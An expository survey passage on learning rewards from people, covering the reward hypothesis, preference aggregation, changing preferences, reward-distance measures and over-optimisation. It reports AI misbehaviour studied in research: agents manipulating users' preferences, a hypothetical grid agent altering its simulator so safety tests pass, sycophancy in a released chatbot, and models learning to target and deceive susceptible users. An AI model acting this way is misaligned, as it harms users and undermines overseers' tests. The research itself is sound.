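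People also revise their beliefs as they gain experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for inferring rewards from imperfect people assume that a person's policy stays fixed. Suppose the user fears the shortcut for 50 trips, then learns that it is safe and makes 50 more. Their share of trips on the shortcut rises from 5% to 73%. A robot that pools all 100 trips would see the user take the shortcut 39% of the time and conclude that it is worth 0.45 less than the long way. That estimate is wrong for both periods, because the user believed the shortcut was worth 3 less at first and 1 more afterwards.

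A robot that allows for the user's learning could treat the change as evidence that the user had been afraid of losing parcels. The change alone could also mean that the user had stopped caring about the flowers. But a change of belief would be more likely if the user had just watched several parcels arrive safely by the shortcut.

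## What a single reward number leaves out

Even an engineer who knows exactly what a user prefers must turn those preferences into one number for each step to train a reinforcement learning agent. Some preferences cannot be expressed this way, and further problems arise when the number has to represent many people or someone whose preferences change.

### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is the claim that every goal or purpose can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a number that the agent receives. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out when this is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between prospects, which are lists of possible histories with a probability for each. A history is a sequence of observations and actions. A reward function expresses the goal if ranking policies by expected return,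 the discounted sum of rewards, gives the same order as the preferences do. The discount factor may vary from step to step.

They prove that a suitable reward on single steps exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | A wish that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The person ranks any two prospects or is indifferent between them | Having no view on how a tidy garden compares with a favour to a neighbour |
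| Transitivity | Someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C | Circular preferences |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of C leaves their order unchanged | A limit on the chance of breaking a parcel |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Refusing any risk of injuring a child, however small, for a faster delivery |
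| Temporal γ-indifference | An earlier step can shrink the preference between two continuations but not reverse it | Wanting the robot to cross each of two lawns once |

The first four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for rational choice. They guarantee a utility function *u* over histories such that the person always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility. These four are enough to define a reward if it may depend on the whole past. The reward for a step is then the utility of the history including that step minus the utility of the history before it, and the rewards add up to the utility of the full history. But calculating this reward may require remembering everything that has happened.

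The fifth condition removes the need for memory. For a step *t* and any two continuations A and B, it requires

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)],

where γ(t) is between 0 and 1. The utility of a history then splits into a reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest.

Setting a limit can easily break independence. Suppose the user wants the fastest delivery that keeps the risk of breakage at or below 10%. A careful route saves one minute with a 10% risk, and a fast route saves two minutes with a 20% risk, so the user prefers the careful one. Now suppose the robot tosses a coin to decide whether to go. The overall risks fall to 5% and 10%, both within the limit, so the user prefers the fast route. Bowling and colleagues show the same kind of reversal in a standard model of constrained goals.

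Someone who thinks rationality requires the five conditions could answer that the user should revise the wish. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, advise designers to ask whether the conditions are appropriate before writing down a reward. Their example is happiness and justice, which some philosophers consider incomparable. This advice matters for an agent that serves a person because a reward function will set an exchange rate between happiness and justice even if the person has none.

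### Two steps that no reward can describe

A reward can always describe a single target policy with one fixed action per state. A designer can give 1 for each action the policy prescribes and −1 for any other, as *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out. The difficulty starts when several policies are acceptable, a case that Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*.

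Suppose the robot passes two junctions on every trip, and at each one it must cross either the left lawn or the right lawn. The user doesn't want to wear out either lawn, so "left then right" and "right then left" are acceptable, but "left, left" and "right, right" are not. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for going left and right at the first junction, and L₂ and R₂ the rewards at the second, with any discounting included. The acceptable routes must have higher returns than the unacceptable ones, so

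L₁ + R₂ > L₁ + L₂

R₁ + L₂ > R₁ + R₂.

Adding the two inequalities makes L₁ + R₁ + L₂ + R₂ greater than itself, which is impossible, so no reward on single steps can express what the user wants. The wish breaks the fifth condition because the first crossing reverses the user's preference for the second.

Markovian rewards can't express some other tasks because mixing the actions of two optimal policies always gives another optimal policy. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) uses this to show that no such reward can express "always go in the same direction" or make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

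It sometimes helps to require only that acceptable routes score higher than unacceptable ones. If the user only wants at least one left turn, a reward of 1 for each left turn puts all three acceptable routes above "right, right". It also ranks "left, left" above the other two, though the user likes all three equally. Any reward that scored those three equally would give "right, right" the same score.

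To see how common such failures are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all environments, some sets had no suitable reward. Failures were more common when the acceptable policies differed more from each other. People's goals are not random sets of policies, so the experiment doesn't show how often a reward would fail to capture a real goal.

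Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It can search for one reward that works in several environments. But some tasks have a suitable reward in each environment and no single reward that works in all of them, so a designer may need to know where the agent will operate.

### What memory costs

The robot can spare the lawns if its state records which one it crossed first. The second junction then becomes two states, "after left" and "after right". The designer can give a reward of 1 for going right after left or left after right, and 0 for everything else, so both acceptable routes have a return of 1 and the other two have 0.

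If the robot records the whole past, the number of possible histories doubles at every junction with two choices. After 20 such junctions, there are 2²⁰ histories, or more than a million. The robot has to learn what to do in each, and anyone inferring the reward from the user's behaviour has many more numbers to estimate from the same data.

A reward that depends on the past often requires only a short summary of it. To wear the lawns evenly over 20 junctions, the robot only has to count its left turns, and the count has at most 21 values. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019), a robot should earn a reward for bringing coffee only if someone has asked for it and is still waiting. One yes-or-no entry in the state can record this. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes a more general device that moves between a fixed number of internal states as events occur. It can express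 many rewards that depend on the past, but not those that require unlimited counting, such as a reward for equal numbers of left and right turns on a trip of any length.

Combining objectives with different discount factors also requires a summary of the past. Suppose the importance of speed halves with every step, while damage to the garden matters the same amount at every step. After three steps, speed matters an eighth as much relative to the garden as it did at the start, so the right trade-off depends on how long the trip has lasted. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) shows that adding one number per objective to the state is enough to track this.

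These repairs require the designer to know in advance which parts of the past matter to the user. They also address only the fifth condition, so the limit on breakages remains a problem. An engineer could instead use several separate reward numbers and set a limit for each, such as one crossing per lawn. Bowling and colleagues cite a proof by Miura that several numbers can express more goals than a single number can, but they note that the additional goals violate at least one of the five conditions.

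### One reward for many people

Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences it helps to represent. Doubling all of one person's rewards leaves that person's preferences unchanged, but it can change which option has the highest total when those rewards are added to someone else's. Developers routinely train one reward model on comparisons from many people, even though comparisons do not supply a common scale for their rewards.

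*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's answers but is not an input to the reward model, such as who is answering. The paper proves that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, Bradley-Terry training combines people's answers into a ranking by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of wins against the others.

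Suppose 60% of users prefer the shortcut to the long way, and the long way to a muddy track. The other 40% care about the flower bed on the shortcut, so they prefer the long way to the track and the track to the shortcut. The shortcut wins 60% of its comparisons with each alternative. The long way wins 40% against the shortcut and 100% against the track, an average of 70%. The reward model therefore ranks the long way highest, although most users prefer the shortcut. If the engineers had left the track out of the comparisons, the shortcut would have ranked highest.

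This gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If more than a third of the shortcut's supporters pretended to prefer the track to the long way, the shortcut would win.

The rule can also neglect a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth −1 to 80% of users and 20 to the rest. Its average value is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, so a chatbot meant to maximise average value should include it. But 80% of the comparisons favour the answer without it, so the reward model scores the answer with it ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 lower.

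More comparisons will not fix this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover even the order of the average values from comparisons alone. The order is usually right if hidden differences affect every option in the same way, but they clearly don't in the case of the grant. They also warn against giving more weight to strong preferences, because catering to the people with the most extreme ones could be dangerous.

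Their own method has the reward model output a range of possible scores for each answer, and a wide range indicates disagreement. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labelling which was which. A standard reward model gave the harmful answer the higher score on 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Scoring each answer by the low end of its range reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. Using the low end helps to avoid harmful answers, but it could also penalise an answer that some users badly need and others dislike.

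### Reward models for individuals

If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, a shared reward model has no good option. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* that always giving the majority's answer displeases 49% of people, while choosing at random in proportion to support displeases everyone about half the time.

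One approach represents reward as a weighted sum of features, as Ziebart and colleagues did for taxi drivers, but gives each user their own weights. The model learns the features from many raters' comparisons. For a new user, it keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights, which takes far less data.

Barreto and colleagues tested this on 500 simulated users who had not contributed to the training data. Each user either liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a response, such as its length or number of adverbs. After 10 comparisons from a new user, the model predicted that user's other choices about 70% of the time, where chance is 50%. Two large language models given the same 10 comparisons in their prompts did no better than chance. Ten comparisons are too few to fully identify a user, because the answers can sort the 2¹³ = 8,192 possible users into at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 groups.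 The model adapted well with 30 comparisons and improved only slightly with more.

Later methods try to get more from the same small amount of data. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses weighted features, but trains the starting weights so that a few adjustments are enough for a new user. It gives extra importance to users whose preferences are hard to learn, and reports better results than earlier methods. *PerSPL* (2026) adds unrated responses, which the model labels itself. Because comparisons don't set a zero point, it first centres each pair's scores on their average, which makes scores for different prompts easier to compare.

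Reported accuracy can be much higher than 70%. *PersRM-R1* (2025) gives 93.8% and 94.6% on two test sets for a model trained with limited personal data, compared with 67.8% and 69.2% for one standard reward model. Barreto and colleagues used different tests, so this method might not beat theirs on the same users.

It is less clear how much these models learn about real individuals. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) tests its method on three widely used benchmarks. Two build users' preferences from aspects of response quality, and the third simulates users by combining existing reward models. These artificial users may be much more consistent than people.

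High accuracy can also come from learning what nearly everyone likes. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) checks for this by giving each user the settings a model fitted to someone else. On a benchmark with recurring users, the swap changed the quality score of the chosen texts by at most 0.0008 on a scale from 0 to 1 for every trained method. The personal part of these models therefore contributed almost nothing on that benchmark, although the score measures overlap with a reference text and could miss differences that users would notice.

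### When the reward changes

A personalised model targets the preferences it currently infers, so it fails to account for later changes in the user or in society, as *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adds such changes to the Markov decision process. The person's *cognitive state* θ includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and they judge each step by a reward function R_θ that depends on this state. The agent's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

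In one example, an agent can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially values this at −100, but one exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further exposure at 100. An agent that adds up Bob's reward as he feels it at each moment gets −100 for the first exposure and 100 for each later one, so over more than two steps its best policy is to convert him. Under Bob's original reward function the agent should never expose him, and under his later one it always should, so no policy is best under both.

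Adding memory to the state solved the problem with the lawns, but adding θ does not solve this one. It lets the agent predict how Bob will judge each action, but someone still has to decide which of his judgements counts. That can't be decided from the numbers, because they would equally fit a patient who dreads physiotherapy until the first session and values every session afterwards. Many people would want the agent to encourage that patient.

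Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible targets and find a flaw in each.

| Reward function that counts | Main flaw |
|---|---|
| The person's current one at each moment | The agent gains by making the person easier to please |
| The one they have at the end | Earlier objections to the agent's influence count for nothing |
| The one they have at the start | The agent may resist later changes of mind |
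| The one they would have had without the agent | The agent gives up on helping them improve on it, and may still influence them badly |
| The current one, with a ban on influencing it | The agent may be able to do very little |
| The current one, looking only one step ahead | Quick forms of influence remain, and the agent is less capable |
| One that the designer considers correct | The designer has to make a contestable moral choice |
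| All of them, each rating the agent's policy at least as good as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

An agent that serves a person's starting reward can act against what the person later wants, even though it gains nothing from changing that reward. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An agent that serves his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, although he would then value each step at −10.

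Making an agent plan less far ahead has mixed effects. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of cases in which a person's reward changes once and irreversibly, that influencing the person becomes optimal over a long enough period if the changed person can provide a higher average reward. Agents that plan over short periods avoid slow manipulation but may choose clickbait, which pleases users at once but loses their trust later.

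Existing training methods favour some of these targets. Recommender systems that maximise clicks are closest to the first. Standard training of chatbots on human feedback resembles the second, because people judge a response after reading it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that learning from demonstrations favours people's early preferences. It argues that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not always bad, and proposes that designers also model how people's evaluations change.

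Carroll and colleagues use examples to prove that each target can fail, but not to estimate how often it would in practice. They are cautiously optimistic, because even without a complete theory, people generally manage to help others whose preferences change. Their model has no direct way to record which changes a person would welcome. For example, a patient might want an assistant to talk them into exercising but not into believing a conspiracy theory. A reward function that also scored changes from one reward function to another could express this preference, though the patient's view of which changes are welcome might itself change.

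## Measuring the error and what optimisation does to it

No learned reward matches a person's underlying reward exactly, so engineers need to tell harmless errors from dangerous ones. The size of the difference between the two reward functions is not enough to do this. Suppose the delivery robot learns the right reward except for a potential of 5 at the midpoint. Over the four possible steps (the shortcut, the two legs of the long way and staying home), the Euclidean distance between the learned and underlying rewards is 7.1. If the robot instead learns an extra penalty of 7 for reaching the midpoint, the distance is 7.0. The distances are almost equal, but only the penalty changes the ranking of policies.

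### Distances that ignore harmless differences

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, devised a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores shaping. It first replaces each reward with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where E is an average over states S and S′ and an action A, all drawn at random. Raising the potential of state *s* by 1 lowers R(s, a, s′) by 1. It also lowers the reward of every other step out of *s* by 1, and because the formula subtracts the average of those rewards, the changes cancel. The γR(s′, A, S′) term does the same for *s′*, and the last term removes any constant added to all rewards.

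EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised functions over a chosen collection of steps, called the *coverage distribution*. Correlation ignores scale, so doubling every reward has no effect. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 when the rewards are perfectly correlated and 1 when they are exact opposites.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, changed the first step so that it also removes redistribution, the shifting of reward between the possible outcomes of a step. One way to do this is to pick any fixed policy, work out its value V(s) in each state, and replace each reward with the average of

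R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) − V(s)

over the possible next states. This is the prediction error from temporal-difference learning, put to a different use. STARC then divides the standardised rewards by their overall size and measures the distance between the results.

If the fixed policy in the delivery example chooses each of the three options a third of the time, its value is 9 at the midpoint and (9 + 8 + 0)/3 = 5.67 at the base. The standardised rewards are 3.33 for the shortcut, 2.33 for setting out on the long way, 0 for its last leg and −5.67 for staying home. The reward with a potential at the midpoint gives the same four numbers. Doubling the rewards doubles all four, and dividing by their size cancels the doubling.

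| Learned reward | Raw distance | STARC distance | Most the user can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything doubled | 12.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Potential of 5 at the midpoint | 7.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Extra penalty of 7 at the midpoint | 7.0 | 0.41 | 7 |
| Steps cost 6 instead of 1 | 8.7 | 0.60 | 8.3 |
| Steps cost 11 instead of 1 | 17.3 | 0.86 | 9 |

The last column gives the largest drop in the user's return when the robot switches to a policy whose learned return is at least as high. With the midpoint penalty, for example, the robot could switch from the long way to a policy that takes the shortcut one time in nine and otherwise stays home. The learned return stays at 1, but the user's return falls from 8 to 1.

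The STARC column uses half the Euclidean distance, so that exact opposites score 1. Two unrelated reward functions are at right angles, so they score about 0.71 on this scale, although Skalse and Abate describe them as scoring close to 0.5.

### What the distances guarantee

Skalse and Abate show why a small distance between the learned reward and the person's true reward limits the damage. If the two reward functions differ by at most ε on every step, the returns they assign to any policy differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). A change of policy that does not lower the learned return can therefore lower the person's true return by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), since the learned return may be off by ε/(1 − γ) for each of the two policies.

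Skalse and colleagues extend this to standardised rewards. They prove that the loss from any such change is at most a constant times the STARC distance times the gap between the person's best and worst possible returns. They also prove a matching lower bound, so when the distance is large, some change of policy causes the person a large loss. Any other measure with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors. But the constants depend on the environment, so a distance of 0.1 does not by itself determine the maximum loss.

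EPIC's guarantee is weaker. Gleave and colleagues prove that following the best policy for the learned reward costs the person at most

16k‖R‖D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true rewards, and *k* limits how much more often the two best policies take any step than the coverage distribution does. With γ = 0.99, k = 10 and a distance of only 0.01, the limit is 160 times the typical reward. An endless stream of typical rewards is worth only 100 times that amount, so the guarantee is of little use here. It also covers only fully optimised policies, while real training usually stops earlier.

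Skalse and colleagues add that the EPIC distance between two rewards can be small even when they differ in every way that matters. This can happen if both give the same huge values to steps that never occur, because those steps then dominate the correlation.

Gleave and colleagues include impossible steps because a step that is impossible in training may become possible later. But a learned reward is least reliable on such steps. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticises EPIC for judging learned rewards on steps unlike those in their training data. STARC avoids this by working with one environment at a time, so engineers have to recalculate it when the environment changes. When building work closes the shortcut and turns the midpoint into a dead end, the STARC distance of the reward with a potential at the midpoint jumps from 0 to 1. That reward now favours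 setting out, but the user would rather the robot stayed home.

Skalse and colleagues compared the measures on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for the comparable version of STARC. In a larger task, where a simulated robot arm reached for a target, they had to estimate the distance from samples. The estimated distance for a shaped copy of the true reward was 0.90 when it should have been 0. For comparison, the estimate for the reversed reward was 1.71. The estimates still ranked the reward functions correctly, but they were too inaccurate to certify that a reward was safe.

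All these distances also require the true reward, which is available in a benchmark but not for a real person. Gleave and colleagues suggest training a reference reward on a large dataset and measuring other rewards against it. Any error in the reference then carries over into the measured distances.

### Good test scores and bad policies

Developers who lack the true reward usually test a reward model on comparisons held out from training. They report its accuracy, the share of pairs in which it gives the preferred option the higher score. Accuracy counts every pair equally, however much is at stake, and it covers only the kinds of behaviour in the test set.

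Suppose one route in 1,000 in the delivery data goes through a neighbour's pond, and this route is worth −50 to the user. A reward model scores every other route correctly but gives this one 10. At most about 0.2% of random pairs of routes include the pond route, so the model's accuracy is at least 99.8%, and its average error is only 60/1,000 = 0.06. But the best other route, the shortcut, scores 9, so a robot that maximises the learned reward takes the pond route every time, with a regret of 59.

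*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2024) proves that a learned reward can have a small average error on its training data and still make a bad policy optimal. Suppose the steps that can occur under some policy, however bad for the person, make up less than a share ε of the training data. A learned reward could be correct on all other steps but give each of these the highest reward found anywhere. The bad policy would then earn the highest possible reward at every step, so it would be optimal under the learned reward. The average error would still be less than ε times the full range of rewards, because the learned reward is wrong only on steps that are rare in the data.

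If the data cover every step, a sufficiently small error guarantees low regret, but the error may have to be extremely small. If an environment has 10,000 bad policies with no steps in common, any dataset gives at least one of them no more than a ten-thousandth of its weight, so the learned reward can be badly wrong about that policy while the average error stays small. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems remain when training penalises the agent for moving away from its original behaviour, as language-model developers commonly do.

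The proof shows that a dangerous reward function can fit the data, but not whether training would find one. Gleave and colleagues built one by hand for a simulated maze. Their "Mirage" reward is correct everywhere except near one spot on the wrong side of a wall, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. On an expert's routes, its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.00005, compared with 0.1 for a reward learned from preference comparisons. But agents trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.6 for the reward learned from comparisons and −5.2 for the true reward. Mixing random movements into the expert's routes exposed the problem, raising Mirage's distance to about 0.4.

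Two other rewards in the same experiment failed, though nobody had designed them to. An algorithm had learned each one from demonstrations while training a policy alongside it, and those policies earned good returns of −5.4 and −5.1. When Gleave and colleagues trained new agents from scratch on the finished rewards, the returns fell to −27.3 and −30.7. The rewards were probably reasonable for the routes the original policies took, but the new agents explored elsewhere.

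### Over-optimisation

The harder an agent optimises, the more likely it is to find places where the reward model is wrong. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to supply the preferences for training smaller proxy models, so they could check the gold score while optimising a proxy. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), the true score typically improves for a while and then often falls, even as the proxy score keeps rising. Larger proxies and more data reduce the problem.

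Researchers measure the amount of optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence K, which is 0 for the original model and grows as the new model's responses become less typical of the original. The simplest way to optimise is *best-of-N*, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Researchers usually take its K to be ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0.64 for the best of 4 and 8.0 for the best of 8,192. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score under best-of-N follows roughly α√K − βK, where α and β depend on the proxy. The score therefore rises at first, then falls as the second term outgrows the first.

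These early experiments trained the proxy once, but many developers collect new comparisons on the latest model's responses and retrain. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of this, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and much smaller proxies. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but some remained after the fourth, and for most methods the gains diminished after the third. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives. Restarting each round from the original language model was the safest choice, since models that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

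Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for how the amount of preference data affects the outcome. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of possible responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a share *p* of all responses suits any given prompt. They prove that after M comparisons, the average improvement over the original model is at most

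σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit from K reflects how far the model has moved. The limit from M arises because M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, and the agent knows nothing about the rest. The best of *n* draws from a bell curve is about σ√(2 ln n) above average, so the ceiling rises very slowly with more data. With p = 0.1, it is 3.3σ for 1,000 comparisons and 4.9σ for a million. Reaching these ceilings would take a K of about 5.3 and 12.2 respectively, roughly equivalent to picking the best of 540 and of 540,000 responses. Optimising beyond that point brings no benefit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

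Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached. With the smallest proxy and error-free preferences, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, and the data for the smallest proxy did not show which of the two fitted better. For the larger proxies with error-free preferences, √(log M) fitted significantly better.

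The experiments support slow, roughly logarithmic returns to data. They did not use human preferences, and the researchers found each peak by checking the gold score, which a developer cannot do. Aouad and colleagues also prove that, with suitably chosen comparisons, optimising the proxy can produce an improvement that grows at the same rate as the ceiling. Neither the experiments nor the proof predicts how far the true score falls when optimisation goes too far.

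### Could the fall be catastrophic?

In Aouad and colleagues' theoretical model, a response that the data provide no information about is no worse on average than a typical response from the original model, so an agent that picks one by mistake neither gains nor loses on average. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make a much more pessimistic assumption about agents that act in the world and are rewarded only for outcomes. They argue that most of the outcomes such an agent could produce by pursuing an arbitrary goal are far worse than the present situation.

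Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with a robot. A robot with random settings falls over and does no harm. A superintelligent robot with a randomly chosen goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal, and almost any such rearrangement would be terrible for people. They define a catastrophe as an expected result below a safety threshold that lies between these two cases, so in their model the danger comes from skill rather than incompetence.

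They then ask how much information about the designer's true reward the learned reward must contain to avoid catastrophe. Their theorem puts the minimum, in bits, at

(1/p) × [v log₂(v/w) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − w))].

Here *v* is the safety threshold and *w* is slightly above the value of optimising an arbitrary goal. For the outcome most likely to be achievable, *p* is the chance that a fully informed agent could bring it about if it tried. The part in square brackets reflects the information needed to identify one safe outcome. Because the designer has to describe the reward before the agent knows which outcomes are possible, the description must cover about 1/*p* safe outcomes for the agent to be likely to find one it can reach.

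With v = 0.5, w = 0.001 and a *p* of one in a billion, the expression in square brackets is about 4 bits and the total is about 4 billion bits. Each comparison gives at most one bit, so this would take at least 4 billion comparisons. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers in practice. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

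One example is an agent that runs the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages few and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits and then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass, which creates a serious risk of a blackout. A designer who foresaw this could forbid it, but the argument is that there are too many such possibilities to foresee.

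The theorem depends on several strong assumptions. The learned reward is fixed in advance, and the agent knows its environment and maximises the reward perfectly. What the designer values is independent of what is achievable. Most importantly, the rewards of different outcomes are independent of each other, so learning that one outcome is bad gives no information about any other. Real preferences violate this last assumption, since a person can rule out an enormous number of outcomes with one short statement, such as that they do not want people to be hurt.

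Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups and all outcomes in a group have the same reward. They argue that grouping makes little difference, because if similar outcomes are equally achievable, a whole group is no easier to reach than a single member. This is doubtful for broad groups. A grid can run normally in many ways, and an agent that cannot achieve one of them can probably achieve another. For such a group *p* could be close to 1, and the minimum would shrink to a few bits. The theorem is therefore best read as a warning about preferences that do not reduce to a few broad categories. It is still an open question how much of what people value is like this.

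Marklund and colleagues also prove that, however little information the designer provides, some learned reward, combined with a suitable limit on how far the agent optimises it, gives a better result than an uninformed policy. The proof requires that some uninformed policies do better than others, and it does not show how to find the right reward or limit. They suggest updating the reward as the agent works, so that the designer need not specify it all at the start. They note that current systems are usually trained for a limited time and then frozen, and leave open whether such systems behave as if pursuing an objective of this kind.

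### Chatbots trained on approval

Companies have already trained chatbots on reactions from millions of users, which gives some evidence of what optimisation does outside the laboratory. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used the "Love" reaction, a heart that users can attach to a message from its Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. Meta chose it partly because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later. Users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. This correlation doesn't show that earning more hearts would keep more users.

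Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a response would receive a heart. Given one response that had received a heart and one that had not, the model would score the first higher about 85% of the time. They then tested it on ten past versions of the chatbot, none of them trained to earn hearts. Each version's average predicted score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts it had produced in live tests.

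Next they trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight of the heart prediction. All three also received reward for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in predicted hearts | – | +18% | +33% |
| Change in actual hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
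| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe responses in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is convincing, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 37%. The 9.7% increase is less certain. Its interval runs from 0.7% to 19% and was calculated as if every prompt were independent, although one user can send many. The 28% increase raised hearts from about 1 to 1.28 per 1,000 messages.

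The chatbot became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and casual companionship. It also learned to say goodbye, since people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The version with the higher weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and it repeatedly said goodbye when a user typed gibberish.

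Han and colleagues' scores show a clear loss of helpfulness at the higher weight, although they write in their introduction that the gains came while maintaining helpfulness and safety. They put the loss at 16%, but that percentage has no fixed meaning because the score's zero point is arbitrary. They found that the lower weight gave a better balance, with little loss of helpfulness and no repetitive goodbyes.

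The reward model predicted hearts well even after training had optimised for them, but hearts were an unreliable measure of what users valued. A correlation of 0.95 shows that the model could forecast hearts, but not that hearts measure how much a conversation helped. Han and colleagues found, for instance, that the model was poor at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones. A user who has just received a confident and friendly answer may not know whether it is accurate, and may give it a heart before finding out.

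A similar signal contributed to a public failure at OpenAI. On 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please. According to OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

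The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the combined changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was a judgement made afterwards, not the result of an experiment that isolated the ratings. The standard evaluations had looked good, and users who tried the update in a live test seemed to like it, but a test of whether users like a model cannot show whether they like it for the wrong reasons. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the update.

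Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users in settings such as therapy-style conversations and booking assistance. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this earned approval. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving well with everyone else.

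If manipulation raises approval among that 2% from 50% to 100%, the overall approval rate rises by only one percentage point, which developers could easily mistake for a small, genuine improvement. But for a model that can identify susceptible users, manipulation raises the chance of approval by 50 percentage points in every conversation with one, so training strongly favours learning to identify them.

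Because the users were simulated, the experiments don't show how often real people would reward such behaviour. Williams and colleagues also found that the usual remedies were unreliable. Mixing in ordinary safety training and using another language model to filter out harmful responses during training both helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes producing subtler manipulation. A likely reason is that a filter removes only the manipulation it detects, and the rest still earns the user's approval.

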